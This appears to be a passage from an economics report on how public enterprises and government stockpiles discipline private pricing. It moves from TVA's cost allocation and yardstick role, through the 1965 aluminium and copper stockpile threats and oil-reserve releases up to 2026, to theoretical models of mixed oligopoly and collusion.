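| Purpose | Separate system | Own equipment | Difference | Part of shared cost | Total charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 225.5 | 41.3 | 184.3 | 103.7 (30%) | 145.0 |
| Flood control | 227.7 | 47.3 | 180.4 | 103.7 (30%) | 151.0 |
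| Power | 374.9 | 128.6 | 246.3 | 138.3 (40%) | 266.9 |

Power therefore paid for 47% of the dams. It also paid for $172 million of plant that had no other use, which brought its total to $438.9 million. If power had borne all the shared cost, its total would have been $646.2 million, or 47% more. This difference is serious but much smaller than the doubling in the example, because power already paid for all of that plant. *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943), an engineering paper about the first three dams, made the same general point that a large disagreement over shared cost has a much smaller effect on each purpose's part of the total.

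The estimate for navigation was the least reliable. In 1926 army engineers predicted that the river would save shippers $22.8 million a year by 1940. In an early study, the Authority predicted savings of $10 million a year by 1946. Its survey for the 1945 allocation found only about $3.5 million, roughly half the annual cost of the hypothetical waterway in the Authority's own calculation. In 1948 the engineers raised the estimate to $8.1 million by assuming that traffic would eventually reach almost twice its 1947 level. But if navigation had been worth only half of what the Authority assumed, the same method would have charged only about 7% more capital to power.

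*Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, a survey of the system's costs and benefits, adds that the Authority entered Wilson Dam in its accounts at an estimated value instead of its original cost. Congress had asked for the present value, and a buyer of surplus war property would have valued the dam the same way. But Roosevelt had wanted private companies to count only the money they had actually invested. McCraw thought the value given to Wilson Dam was essentially arbitrary, though vital to the first rates.

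### Interest and taxes

Even dividing the dams' costs perfectly among their uses would not have settled how to treat interest and taxes. A critic published by FEE, an American free-market foundation, argued that when the Authority claimed to pay its own way, it usually left out interest and federal taxes and charged navigation and flood control to taxpayers, on the assumption that they got their money's worth.

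Interest was probably a bigger problem than the critics' arguments about flood damage. Each percentage point of interest on the power program's $438.9 million of capital came to $4.4 million a year. In 1947 Congress required the Authority to pay the Treasury $348.2 million over about forty years. Equal payments over that period, without interest, would be worth only about 64% of that sum when discounted at 2.4%, the rate federal reviewers used in 1949, and about 43% at 5%, which is closer to what a private borrower might have paid.

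Taxes are easier to correct for. A private company has to recover its taxes from its customers, so a fair test of its efficiency would take them out of its price before comparing the rest. It would be a mistake to count the whole tax gap as waste by the company or as a saving to the public, since someone else has to pay the taxes that the Authority does not.

### Willkie's objection and the Authority's reply

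Willkie's objection is strongest as a complaint that the Authority measured its own performance. It chose its own accounting method and set its own rates, with no state or federal commission to review them. Until its sales grew, public money could cover the gap between its prices and its costs. A private company that matched those prices could go bankrupt even if it was well run, and its shareholders would have lost their savings to a competitor that their own taxes had helped to finance. The Authority also did more than provide a comparison. From 1935 it could lend towns the money to buy out private lines, so the company might have to sell to the same competitor that was reducing the value of its business.

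The Authority could answer that the government had wanted a navigable river and flood protection anyway. Charging the whole cost of a dam to power would have made a farmer in Mississippi pay for Chattanooga's flood protection through his electricity bill. Power customers already gave up about a tenth of average generation so that the reservoirs had room for floodwater. The private companies' accounts were hardly a neutral standard either, if they counted as capital hundreds of millions of dollars that nobody had invested.

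The TVA's best evidence came in 1949, when Nelson Lee Smith, the chairman of the Federal Power Commission, calculated that power revenue at the rates then in force could repay the whole investment, including navigation and flood control, with interest, within fifty years. If he was right, the TVA's low rates did not depend on shifting part of the dams' cost to another account.

Smith's calculation answers the charge about shared costs better than the charge about the 1933 rates. By 1949 demand had been growing for years, and the Authority still borrowed on a government's terms. Willkie was right that the first rates were not a fair measure of what a private company could charge. But his own subsidiary and its neighbours managed to cut their rates by an average of 30%. They may have accepted temporary losses to keep their customers, but it seems at least as likely that their old rates had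 been well above cost.

A federal appeals court wrote in 1984 that people regarded the yardstick idea as "somewhat of a failure" because utilities' rates were so hard to compare (cited in Neuburger). Regulators later used a broader version, comparing many firms' costs with each other.

### Measuring the threat

The private rate cuts near the Authority suggest that its competition lowered prices, but electricity prices could have fallen for other reasons. Generating equipment was improving, the Depression had made high bills unpopular, and Congress was attacking the holding companies.

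In *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition*, Emmons (1993) argued from statistical evidence that Roosevelt's mixture of direct and indirect competition had worked better than regulating each utility as a natural monopoly. Emmons (1997) compared 1930 with 1942, using data on individual companies and markets in cities of at least 50,000 people. He estimated supply and demand together, because price affects how much electricity people use and usage affects the cost of supplying it. He found that regulation, public ownership and competition each helped to lower prices.

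Large cities may not have been typical, however. In *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, Kitchens and Jaworski (2016) collected prices from more than 15,000 markets, which covered nearly all the electricity generated for American homes. For ordinary monthly use, the gap between public and private prices was small in 1935 and negligible in 1940.

Private companies may have kept their rates low for fear of a public takeover. That would explain why public and private rates differed little, and why a town seems to have gained little by owning its utility. Kitchens and Jaworski lean towards this explanation. They suggest that complaints from voters and the possibility of municipal ownership restrained private companies, while elections and the growth of private supply restrained public ones.

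One would also expect a negligible gap if ownership had never mattered much, so the average alone can't show whether the threat worked or was irrelevant. A better test would compare private rate cuts in towns that were free to vote for a public utility with those in similar towns where state law prevented it. It would also follow prices around the date when a town became able to buy cheap federal power. Lawyers call the mechanism "franchise competition", meaning competition between public and private bodies for the right to serve a town. Reiter (1998), in *Competition Between Public and Private Distributors in a Restructured Power Industry*, recalled that for years this was the only significant competition in the industry.

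The valley's history suggests that the threat of losing customers did more to lower private companies' rates than the Authority's value as a measure of costs. The companies cut their rates between 1933 and 1936, when the Authority had little power to sell and its costs were largely guesses. A regulator would have had to wait for reliable figures, but the companies were already under pressure because a town could vote to leave them and Lilienthal had made it plain that he wanted its business. Still, the threat was believable partly because people could see the posted rates. A voter in a neighbouring town didn't need to understand how the Authority divided the cost of Norris Dam to notice that electricity was half the price where the Authority supplied it.

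### Cheap power and local growth

Supporters also hoped that cheap electricity would make the valley richer. By the Authority's own account, income per person rose from 44% of the national average to 61% in its first twenty years. Those figures don't show how much of the rise would have happened without the Authority, since the same years included a world war and much new industry in the South.

Kitchens (2014), in *The Role of Publicly Provided Electricity in Economic Development*, followed counties from 1929 to 1955 and found that the Authority had little effect on economic growth in the South. He attributed this to the Authority's institutional history and the contracts it had signed to expand.

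Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, were more favourable. They found that early gains in farm employment later disappeared, while gains in manufacturing lasted. Using a model of the national economy, they also estimated that the Authority's direct investments produced gains in national manufacturing productivity worth more than the programme cost. But losses elsewhere offset the extra benefit from factories clustering in the valley.

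If the yardstick worked and private companies outside the Authority's area lowered their rates, neighbouring counties got cheaper electricity too, and a study that used those counties for comparison would understate the Authority's effect. Kitchens's article opens with the Authority's 1965 claim that its low rates spread outwards like ripples from a pebble. Neither growth study really tests the yardstick, though, because dams, flood protection and new roads could make a region more productive even if every private utility ignored the Authority's prices.

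### The fence

The Authority's contracts with its distributors did much to turn it into a monopoly. A town utility or cooperative that signed an "all-requirements" contract had to buy all its electricity from the Authority. This was a sensible defence in the 1930s, when the Authority was building dams faster than it was finding customers, and a city that had once bought from a private company might go back to it. By the 1950s the Authority had few private rivals left in the valley, but the contracts were still in force.

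The neighbouring private utilities then wanted to contain the Authority. *Not Just Another Utility* (Welton, Phillips and Luke, 2025) describes how pressure from these utilities led Congress to refuse money for new plant and bar the Authority from paying for it out of surplus earnings. In 1955 a federal task force under Herbert Hoover recommended closing the Authority down. The directors concluded that depending on Congress for money threatened the Authority's survival, and asked for permission to borrow. The private utilities objected that an Authority with its own funds would carry cheap power beyond the valley.

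The compromise of 1959 gave each side what it most wanted. The Authority could sell bonds, at first up to $750 million, to finance its own growth. In return, it could not expand beyond the territory it had served on 1 July 1957, a boundary that became known as the fence.

This nearly ended the Authority's role as a yardstick. People outside the fence could still compare their bills with those inside, but a private company just over the line no longer had to worry that its towns would switch to the Authority. Towns kept the right to build their own systems, which Roosevelt had called the birch rod, but the threat was less convincing without a cheap federal supplier to buy from.

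Congress later protected the Authority from outside competitors as well. In 1992 it allowed federal regulators to make utilities carry competitors' power on their transmission lines, but exempted the Authority from carrying power for use inside the fence. Bristol, Virginia, got an exception through its congressman. The city left the Authority for a private supplier and expected to save about $70 million over seven years. Welton and colleagues report that the Authority threatened legal action to recover its lost investment, tried to take Bristol's large industrial customers and warned of blackouts. One would expect these tactics from the private monopolies the Authority was founded to discipline. Bristol returned in 2008, after a decade away, because wholesale prices outside had risen.

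By then a large debt had given the Authority its own reason to hold on to its customers, since lenders are more comfortable if customers can't leave. It had planned the biggest nuclear programme of any utility in the world, on the old theory that cheap power would create demand. This time costs overran, demand grew more slowly than expected, and the Authority had to raise its rates and cancel plants. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1999, a Kentucky senator complained that it had run up $26 billion of debt despite being a monopoly.

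### Recent judgments

In 2019 the Authority asked its distributors to sign twenty-year contracts that renew automatically every year. A utility that wants to leave must give twenty years' notice, and it loses a discount as soon as it gives notice. In 2021 four distributors asked federal regulators to let them bring in outside power over the Authority's lines, but the regulators refused. Neuburger argues that the Authority accumulated so much power over its customers, despite having no shareholders, because it was insecure. Whenever competitors or politicians threatened it, it tightened its hold on the region, and its debt made that hold more valuable.

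Welton and colleagues find that the Authority's electricity is cheaper and cleaner than that of private utilities in the region. But it has resisted wind and solar power, which they think would be cheaper still, and is planning one of the country's largest expansions of gas generation. They attribute these problems to confusion about who is in charge. The Authority has no shareholders to discipline it, and successive reforms have weakened public control without replacing it.

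They consider two remedies. The first is for Congress to end the Authority's monopoly and make it compete for its distributors, which would expose it to the same pressure it once put on Willkie. The second, which they prefer, is to keep the Authority whole, strengthen its board, give the public more say in its plans, and restore some federal funding. The board could not lead a reform in the spring of 2025, because President Trump had fired two of its members and left it with fewer than the five directors it needs to act.

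## Government stockpiles against producers' prices, 1965 to 2026

By 1965 the United States government had sold the wartime plants that made Reynolds and Kaiser rivals to Alcoa, but it still owned a large stock of aluminium. The National Research Council's *Managing Materials for a Twenty-first Century Military* (2008) traces the American stockpile to laws of 1938 and 1939 that provided money for strategic materials. By the mid-1960s the stockpile held 1.4 million tons of surplus aluminium, just over half of what the industry could make in a year. When the producers raised their prices in autumn 1965, President Lyndon Johnson's administration threatened to sell some of the surplus.

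### Three offers of aluminium

Olin Mathieson, Reynolds and Kaiser were the first to announce that they would raise the price of aluminium, by half a cent to 25 cents a pound, or about 2%. Time's *Prices* reported that even some government economists thought the industry had as good a case as any for charging more. It was earning only 4.9% on its investment, running at full capacity and paying higher wages. But Gardner Ackley, President Johnson's chief economic adviser, told him that profits were high and the increase was unjustified. Alcoa followed on 8 November. The matching increases are consistent with tacit collusion, but full order books and rising wages would also have pushed all four companies to raise prices.

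Johnson was also worried about steel, because he expected steelmakers to raise their prices if the aluminium companies got away with raising theirs. He wanted to avoid a public quarrel, so officials denied that the stockpile sales were connected to prices. The denials are hard to believe. On 8 November Buford Ellington, who ran the Office of Emergency Planning, spoke by phone with Alcoa's president, John Harper. According to the summary of the recording in Miller Center's *Conversation with BUFORD ELLINGTON and JOHN HARPER, November 8, 1965* (1965), Ellington discussed releasing aluminium for the Vietnam War and asked about a price rollback in the same call.

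The administration first said it would sell 100,000 tons. It raised the figure to 200,000 when Alcoa joined the price increase, and to 300,000 after Alcoa's negotiator vowed the producers would hold firm. Harper hurried to the Pentagon the same day. On the evening of 10 November he telephoned Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, and cancelled the increase. Reynolds and Olin Mathieson withdrew theirs a few hours later, according to the Detroit Free Press (1965).

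Hardly any of the promised metal can have reached a customer by then, so the sales themselves did not bring the price down. The threat of sales may have done so, though it is not obvious why. Time's *Prices*, an earlier article under the same heading, expressed doubt that 200,000 tons would have much effect. The industry could not meet demand even at full capacity, the armed forces expected to need about 200,000 tons more in 1966, and the law required the government to sell at the market price. Johnson's assistant Joseph Califano recalled in *Interview XIV* (1987) that officials had expected 200,000 tons alone to force the price down, but that this was not enough.

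The last offer added 100,000 tons, less than 4% of the industry's annual capacity. It probably had more effect than its size suggests because the companies had just watched the government triple its offer, and another 1.1 million tons were still to come. The industry had taken only about 160,000 tons of federal metal in the two years to spring 1965.

But the companies had other reasons to give in. The Defense Department was the biggest buyer of aluminium, and as soon as Alcoa backed down, McNamara announced that he would buy 300,000 to 400,000 tons in 1966, about double the 1965 figure. He also promised to keep stockpile sales below 200,000 tons that year and to resume talks on disposing of the whole surplus in an orderly way. Alcoa said that the government's insistence had "compelled" it to cancel the increase. That insistence could refer to the stockpile, the contracts or the President's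 displeasure.

### Copper, steel and a second attempt

Aluminium producers were unusually easy to threaten. In the same month, American copper companies raised their price from 36 to 38 cents a pound, following an increase in Chile. Johnson's *Memorandum for Honorable Buford Ellington, Director, Office of Emergency Planning* approved the immediate release of 200,000 tons of copper on the ground that the common defence required it. But Califano remembered that the government's copper stockpile was too small to force the price down. A metals broker whom Johnson consulted said that the American price would fall only if Chile's did.

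Johnson sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to see Chile's president. Califano thought that Chile had agreed to lower its price in return for $10 million or $15 million in American aid, though he warned that he could be well off on the sum. By 22 November all but one of the American companies had reversed their increases. But with new copper held at 36 cents, scrap copper was selling for more, and officials feared speculation. They had no authority over the commodity exchanges but persuaded them to double traders' required deposit to 20%.

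When steelmakers raised prices soon afterwards, the administration had no steel to sell. Time reported that the administration instead used the government's steel purchases to put pressure on the steelmakers.

Large sales from the stockpile followed. The General Services Administration's *Administrator's Annual Report, Fiscal Year 1966* lists sales commitments of $134.4 million for aluminium and $383.9 million for copper in the year to June 1966. At the old price of 24.5 cents a pound, the aluminium would come to about 270,000 tons. But the agency normally avoided anything like a price war. By law, it had to get the best return it could with the least disruption to the market. It consulted each industry about releases, held back when demand was weak, and reported virtually no adverse effect on private companies' markets. Sales on those terms will not frighten producers unless the White House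 intervenes.

The aluminium producers later tried to raise prices again, and Time reported that this time the administration responded with criticism. By then both sides had discussed selling the surplus gradually, and a company that expects gradual government sales has less reason to fear a sudden large one.

### Buying from a cartel in order to undersell it

Johnson's officials already had the metal, but Nichols and Zeckhauser (1977), in *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices*, asked whether a government should buy a cartel's product in order to sell it in competition with the cartel later. They were writing after the oil embargo of 1973, when Americans worried that producers of coffee, bauxite and other commodities would copy the oil exporters.

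Their simplest model lasts two years. The cartel acts as a single seller, and production and storage are free. At a price p, customers use K − ap units a year, where K is the amount they would use if the commodity were free and a is how many fewer units they use each time the price rises by 1. If K is 100 and a is 1, a cartel facing no stockpile charges 50 and sells 50 units each year.

In the first year the cartel sets its price, customers buy what they want, and the government then decides how much to buy and store. In the second year the cartel sets a new price, customers buy again, and the government sells its whole stock. Everyone can foresee what the others will do, so the solution works backward from the second year.

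If the government has stored S units, the cartel can sell only K − ap − S in the second year. Its revenue is p(K − ap − S), which is highest when

second-year price = (K − S) / 2a

With K at 100 and a at 1, every 10 units in the stockpile lower that price by 5. The cartel's best response is to sell 5 fewer units, so customers use only 5 more.

The government now decides how much to store. When it sells a stored unit, it receives the second-year price. The extra unit also makes everything that customers buy from the cartel slightly cheaper, and with this demand curve they save a total of half the second-year price. So the government keeps buying until the first-year price equals one and a half times the second-year price, discounted for a year's interest. At 5% interest, the second-year price will be 70% of the first-year price. The cartel knows this and chooses the first-year price that earns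 it the most over the two years.

| | Either year, no stockpile | First year, with stockpile | Second year, with stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 50 | 51.7 | 36.2 |
| Customers use | 50 | 48.3 | 63.8 |
| Government | – | buys 27.6 | sells 27.6 |
| Cartel sells | 50 | 75.9 | 36.2 |

The first-year price is 3.4% above the monopoly price, and the second-year price is 27.6% below it. Over both years, consumers gain 7.7% after paying for the government's losses on the stockpile, and the cartel gains 6.0%. Both can gain because the lower second-year price allows some of the trade that monopoly pricing had prevented.

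The government loses 30% on every unit it stores, even before interest, because it buys at 51.7 and sells at 36.2. No speculator would accept this loss. An individual customer would not either, since most of the benefit would go to other people. Nichols and Zeckhauser think this is a reason for governments to hold such stocks.

### Why the cartel gains

The cartel benefits from a policy designed to lower its prices because it could always ignore the stockpile and charge 50 in both years. Customers would then use 50 units each year as before, and every unit would still come from the cartel, the only producer. The government's purchases would just bring some of the cartel's income forward. If the cartel chooses different prices, it must expect to do even better.

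This argument depends on Nichols and Zeckhauser's assumption that the cartel stays united, but real members might react differently. In the example, the cartel earns 3,924 in the first year and 1,311 in the second, compared with 2,500 in each year without a stockpile. A member tempted to cheat in the first year can take larger orders from the others and has less future profit to lose. That should make the cartel harder to hold together, although a two-year model is too short to measure the effect on the patience threshold. Nichols and Zeckhauser called for models of how producers deal with one another.

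Consumers gain much more over longer periods. In a twenty-year version with 5% interest, they gain 48.5%, while the cartel's gain peaks at 16.8% at a twelve-year horizon and declines at longer ones. If the contest never ends, the government doesn't have to run down its stock. It keeps the stock as a threat and sells some whenever the cartel fails to lower its price as expected.

If storage cost nothing, doing that would eventually require the government to hold more than thirty times what customers would use in a year if the product were free. In an example based loosely on OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, storage and production costs reduce the stock to 98 billion barrels, and the price falls from $7.57 a barrel to $3.76.

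Much depends on which side can commit itself in advance. If the government could promise to store 100 units if the first-year price was low enough, and nothing otherwise, the cartel would accept a price of about 28.5 that year. Customers would then pay nothing in the second year, and the cartel would earn the same as it would without a stockpile. If the cartel could instead threaten to sell nothing in the second year unless the government bought on the cartel's terms, consumers would be worse off than without a stockpile.

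### Countries that store nothing, and resources that run out

Most commodities have customers in many countries, and a country that stores nothing still gets the lower price in the second year and avoids the loss on the stock. In the two-year example, a small country that left the storing to everyone else would gain about 27%, compared with 7.7% for the countries that stored. Each government therefore has a reason to stay out of a joint stockpile, and that reason gets stronger as more governments join.

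Consumers do slightly better with two equal countries storing separately than with one united buyer. The two countries store less than 60% as much, but the cartel has to offer them a lower first price to make them store anything. Consumers' gains shrink as the number of countries grows beyond two, and eventually nobody stores anything.

Nichols and Zeckhauser were much less confident about resources that can run out. If the total amount in the ground is fixed, storing some of it this year doesn't create more for next year. Next year's price cannot fall below the level at which customers would use up everything left.

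The cartel can exploit this limit. Suppose there are only 103 units for both years. A higher first-year price makes customers use less now, which leaves more for later and lets the second-year price fall further. This gives the government a reason to store more even though it is paying more. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, the cartel raises the first-year price from 50 to about 57, and the government responds by storing 20 units. Compared with having no stockpile, the cartel gains 5% and consumers lose about 7%.

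Both sides would do better in that example if the price stayed at 50 and the government stored 53 units. But once the cartel had charged 50, the government would prefer to store only 20, so the cartel would have no reason to trust it. Nichols and Zeckhauser found the result "somewhat disturbing" because most of the commodities that governments were thinking of storing, including oil, were exhaustible.

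### When speculators buy the stock

If a government tries to hold a price down indefinitely, rather than lower it once, speculators can defeat it, as they did with gold, silver and tin before 1980. Salant (1980), in *The Vulnerability of Price Stabilization Schemes to Speculative Attack*, explained why speculators tend to buy the government's remaining stock all at once, long before customers would have used it up.

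Suppose a government offers to buy or sell oil at a fixed price, and nobody will find any more oil. Customers gradually run down the stock. Without speculators, the price would stay fixed until the last barrel was sold and then jump. Anyone who bought just before the jump would make an immediate profit, so speculators will buy before the stock runs out.

Speculators also have a reason not to buy too early. After they take the stock, the price has to rise at the rate of interest, or they would have earned more by investing elsewhere. The more oil they have to sell, the lower the price from which that rise must start. If they buy while the stock is still large, the price drops below what they paid. They therefore attack when the stock has shrunk to the size at which the price starts at the official level and rises smoothly from there.

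Suppose customers use 100 − p units a year at price p, the official price is 50 and interest is 5%. Rising at the rate of interest, the price would take about fourteen years to go from 50 to 100, where customers stop buying, and they would use about 386 units in that time. Speculators therefore buy the government's whole stock when it falls to about 386 units. Customers use 50 units a year at the official price, so the government loses its stock nearly eight years before they would have used it up.

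New supplies don't necessarily prevent this. Salant added random harvests and assumed that the average harvest matched what people used at the official price. Even then, a run of poor harvests will almost certainly push the stock below the danger point sooner or later, and a larger initial stock only delays the attack. Salant also pointed out that producers of an exhaustible resource benefit from such a scheme, because the government's purchases raise the price at the start.

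A government can avoid offering speculators such a safe bet by announcing how much it will sell without promising a price. Johnson's officials did this with aluminium, and the United States has generally done it with oil.

### Oil reserves and the reason for a shortage

The United States set up the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975, after the oil embargo of 1973. It stores crude oil in salt caverns along the coasts of Texas and Louisiana. According to the Department of Energy's *SPR Quick Facts*, the reserve peaked at 726.6 million barrels in December 2009. Nichols and Zeckhauser's permanent stock of 98 billion barrels would have been about 135 times as large. Their model covered all of OPEC's exports, but the gap suggests that the reserve is far too small to hold down the world price by itself.

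The main purpose of a government oil stockpile is to replace oil that producers cannot deliver, for example because of a war or a hurricane. This is easier than countering a deliberate cut. Producers who have lost a port or a pipeline can't respond to a release by withholding more oil, so nearly all the extra supply reaches customers. When producers are restricting output on purpose, they can cut further, and in Nichols and Zeckhauser's model this offsets half of whatever the government sells. They can also wait, since the government's stock is limited and they can usually go on producing.

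After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States sold 180 million barrels of oil from its reserve over about six months, or roughly a million barrels a day. In July 2022, the US Treasury estimated that American and allied releases together had lowered petrol prices by 17 to 42 cents a gallon. The Treasury was assessing its own government's policy, and the range is wide because it is hard to know what prices would have been without the releases.

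In October 2022, as those sales were ending, OPEC and its partners lowered their output targets by 2 million barrels a day, citing a weaker economic outlook. Several members had already been missing their targets, so actual production fell by less. But a real cut of half that size would have taken as much oil off the market as the American sales had been adding. The release had helped with a disruption caused by war, but producers could still restrict supply once the release ended.

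China had used its reserves in 2021 mainly to relieve manufacturers of rising costs. It auctioned copper, aluminium and zinc from its state stockpile in several rounds and held its first public auction of crude oil from the national reserve that September. The quantities were small. The oil, about 7.4 million barrels, was less than China imported in a day, and the aluminium was less than 1% of a year's Chinese output. Aluminium went on getting dearer until October, while power shortages were keeping smelters from producing more. The sales probably helped the firms that bought the metal, but they are weak evidence about cartels, because the main obstacle was a lack of electricity and not an agreement among sellers. (China's own restrictions on rare earths are closer to a cartel's, and governments have answered those mostly by financing new producers.)

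### The releases of 2026

The largest test of oil reserves so far began with the war between the United States and Iran at the end of February 2026. Iranian attacks slowed tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most of the Persian Gulf's oil. On 11 March, the Trump administration announced that it would release up to 172 million barrels, according to Fox Business' *Oil in US Strategic Petroleum Reserve falls to lowest level since 1983* (2026). The EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency, described this as the American share of the 400 million barrels of crude oil and refined products that members of the International Energy Agency, a group of oil-consuming countries, planned to release.

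The agency's plan partly addresses the problem of countries that rely on others to store oil. It spreads the cost among the agency's members, although non-members also benefit from any fall in the world price. The whole release of 400 million barrels would replace only twenty days of normal traffic through the strait, which carried about 20 million barrels a day before the war.

American deliveries began slowly and then sped up. The reserve fell from 415.4 million barrels in mid-March to 397.9 million in late April. Reuters' *Record oil draw from US emergency reserve* (2026) reported that 9.9 million barrels left it in one week in May, or about 1.4 million a day. By 28 August it held 286.6 million, about 40% of its capacity, according to The Pulse of NH's *US oil reserve hits 44-year-low amid Iran war, global energy shortage* (2026).

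The releases were meant to help lower fuel prices, but petrol was still above $4 a gallon in early September, and oil had recently gone above $92 a barrel. Prices might have been higher still without the releases. The oil also supplied more than American drivers. Reuters' *Oil stocks in US Strategic Petroleum Reserve fall to lowest since 1983* (2026) attributed the rapid fall in US crude stocks to strong demand from exporters as well as refiners. When a country releases oil into a market that trades freely with the rest of the world, foreign buyers compete for it.

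The reserve was meant for a disruption like this one, and the Gulf producers whose tankers could not get through had no need to restrict output to keep prices high. But the release leaves the government with less oil to use against a deliberate cut. The reserve fell by about 129 million barrels between mid-March and the end of August, three quarters of the promised release. If the United States delivers the rest and puts nothing back, the reserve will hold about 243 million barrels, less than its previous recorded low of 270.5 million in 1982, a figure given in S&P Global's *US strategic oil reserve falls to lowest level since 1983* (2026).

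The August level might also be below the minimum the reserve needs to operate safely. A Senate Energy Committee document (2026), openly critical of the President, cites experts who put the generally accepted minimum between 250 and 300 million barrels, and the August level was already within that range. If sales had continued at May's record pace, the reserve would have fallen to 250 million barrels in less than four weeks.

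Producers can follow all of this because the government publishes the reserve's level every week. If they restricted output now, they would know roughly how long to wait for the sales to stop. They would also know that the government wanted to buy oil to refill its caverns, and that a large buyer in a hurry would help them keep the price up.

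## Economic theory since 1966: when a public firm weakens collusion and when it joins

Unlike a stockpile, a public firm that makes the product can keep selling as long as it covers its costs or the government covers its losses. Economists have built mathematical models of such firms since 1966. In most of these models, the public firm lowers prices. It is much less clear whether it also makes it harder for private firms to collude, and in some models the public firm does best by colluding with them.

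### A regulator inside the market

In 1966 Merrill and Schneider proposed putting a government firm into an industry dominated by a few sellers. Poyago-Theotoky credits them with starting the study of mixed oligopoly. They saw the government firm as a middle course between government ownership of the whole industry and private ownership under regulation and antitrust law. Harris and Wiens made the idea more precise in 1980 by having the public firm promise to produce whatever part of the efficient output the private firms don't.

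In the simplest version of the theory, the public firm can make any quantity at the same unit cost as its rivals and wants the greatest combined gain for customers and producers. It therefore ends up making everything. In the three-firm market used earlier, it would keep producing until the price fell to the unit cost of 10, which would leave the private firms with no reason to form a cartel or even to stay in business.

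De Fraja and Delbono avoided this in 1989 by assuming that each extra unit costs a firm more to make than the last. The public firm then stops when another unit would cost more to make than it sells for, and the private firms supply the rest. In this model, which became the standard one, the private firms earn a profit and therefore have something to gain from collusion.

Economists also had to decide which firms move first. Harris and Wiens had the public firm announce its plan before the others chose their output, while a 1984 model had it respond to them. Poyago-Theotoky points out that neither choice came with a justification. The order of moves matters a good deal in the three-firm market.

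### Adding a public firm to the three-firm market

Without a public firm, the three private firms charge 32.5 if they compete and 55 if they collude, and their patience threshold is 4/7. Suppose the government opens a fourth firm that makes 30 units whatever the others do. If the private firms compete, each makes 15 units, the price is 25 and each earns 225. If they collude, each makes 10 units, the price is 40 and each earns 300. A cheater does best by making 20 units, which earns it 400. The threshold is (400 − 300)/(400 − 225), which is still 4/7.

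The public firm has cut the cartel's price by 15, a large benefit to customers. But it has also cut the profits from colluding, cheating and competing, each to four-ninths of what it was, so the cartel is as stable as before. Colluding still earns each member a third more than competing.

A public firm that responds to the others has a different effect. Suppose its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, is 10 plus the number of units it already makes, and that it produces until this equals the price. If the private firms make Q units between them, the public firm makes 45 − Q/2, so it replaces half of every unit they withdraw. When the private firms compete, each of the four firms makes 18 units, the price is 28 and each private firm earns 324.

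Suppose the private firms now form a cartel and choose their most profitable output while treating the public firm's output as fixed. They cut back, the public firm expands, and they cut back again, until the cartel and the public firm each make 30 units. The price is then 40, and each of the three private firms earns 300, less than it would have earned by competing.

A cartel that foresaw the public firm's reaction would cut output less. Its most profitable total is 45 units, or 15 for each member. The public firm makes 22.5 units, the price is 32.5 and each member earns 337.5. That is only 4% more than the members earn by competing. Customers pay no more than they did when the three firms competed without a public firm.

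The 4% figure depends on the assumption that the private firms foresee the public firm's reaction when they collude but not when they compete. This could be reasonable, since a cartel that keeps the same quotas month after month can watch the public firm adjust to them, while a firm competing for itself may take the public firm's current output as given. But if competing firms also foresaw the reaction, each would produce more, expecting the public firm to cut its output. Each would then earn only 253, and colluding would again raise its profit by a third.

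| Public firm | Price if private firms compete | Price if they collude | Profit each, competing | Profit each, colluding | Gain from colluding | Patience threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 55 | 506.25 | 675 | 33% | 4/7 |
| Always makes 30 | 25 | 40 | 225 | 300 | 33% | 4/7 |
| Responds, and private firms never foresee it | 28 | 40 | 324 | 300 | −7% | – |
| Responds, and only a cartel foresees it | 28 | 32.5 | 324 | 337.5 | 4% | 25/49 |
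| Responds, and private firms always foresee it | 21.25 | 32.5 | 253.1 | 337.5 | 33% | 4/7 |

When only the cartel foresees the public firm's reaction, the threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.51. A cheater can produce 18.75 units before the public firm adjusts, which earns it 351.6. Cheating therefore gains it 14 once and loses it 13.5 in every later period. The firms gain little by forming the cartel, but it is slightly easier to sustain once formed.

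All of these figures come from models in which products are identical, demand falls linearly as price rises, every firm knows the others' costs, and one act of cheating ends the cartel permanently. The public firm in these models always follows its rule, even during a price war, and never colludes with the other firms.

### Easier to sustain, but worth less

Published results appear to conflict. Correia-da-Silva and Pinho (2018), in *Collusion in mixed oligopolies and the coordinated effects of privatization*, studied public firms that maximise the combined gains of customers and producers in a market where marginal costs rise with output. They found that such firms make private collusion harder to sustain and may make it unprofitable. Colombo (2016), in *Mixed oligopolies and collusion*, found that a larger government stake in a firm outside the cartel may help the cartel's private firms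 collude.

A model of electricity markets in *May a greener technology mix mitigate market power?* (Escrihuela-Villar, Gutiérrez-Hita and Vicente-Pérez, 2024) helps to explain how both could be right. Each generator offers a schedule of how much power it will sell at every price. The state generator aims to increase both its own profit and its customers' gains, and stays out of any cartel. Private generators can sustain collusion more easily when the state keeps this generator than when it sells it, but they gain less from colluding and customers lose less from it.

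In their model, the price is lowest when private generators compete with a state generator. It is higher when all the generators are private and compete, higher again when private generators collude alongside a state one, and highest when the whole industry is private and colludes. So a state generator only partly offsets the harm from a cartel. Part of the benefit comes from keeping one large generator out of the cartel, since the authors assume it would join if the state sold it.

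They recommend keeping the state generator where there are few private ones, but acknowledge that they did not model hard limits on capacity. This is a serious omission for electricity, because a state generator already running at full capacity can't replace the power that others withhold.

A public firm raises the patience threshold, making the cartel more fragile, if it mainly reduces the profit from colluding. The threshold falls if the firm mainly reduces the profit from cheating, or from competing after the cartel breaks up. Which effect is larger depends on the shape of costs, how the firms compete and the public firm's objective. The price matters more to customers than the threshold does, and they are much better off with a stable cartel that charges 32.5 than with a fragile one that charges 55.

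### Selling the public firm

The argument about privatisation also changes if firms can collude. De Fraja and Delbono compared a market containing one public firm with the same market after that firm was sold, assuming that the private firms competed in both cases. They found that selling the public firm raises the combined gains of customers and producers if there are enough private firms.

Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each firm's marginal cost starts at zero and rises by 1 with every unit. One public firm competes with three private ones. It makes 28.6 units while each of them makes 14.3, so its last unit costs twice as much to make as theirs. After privatisation, all four make 16.7 units. Total output falls and customers pay more, but production costs fall by slightly more than the lost units were worth to customers. The combined gains of customers and firms therefore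 rise by only 0.3%, from 3,878 to 3,889.

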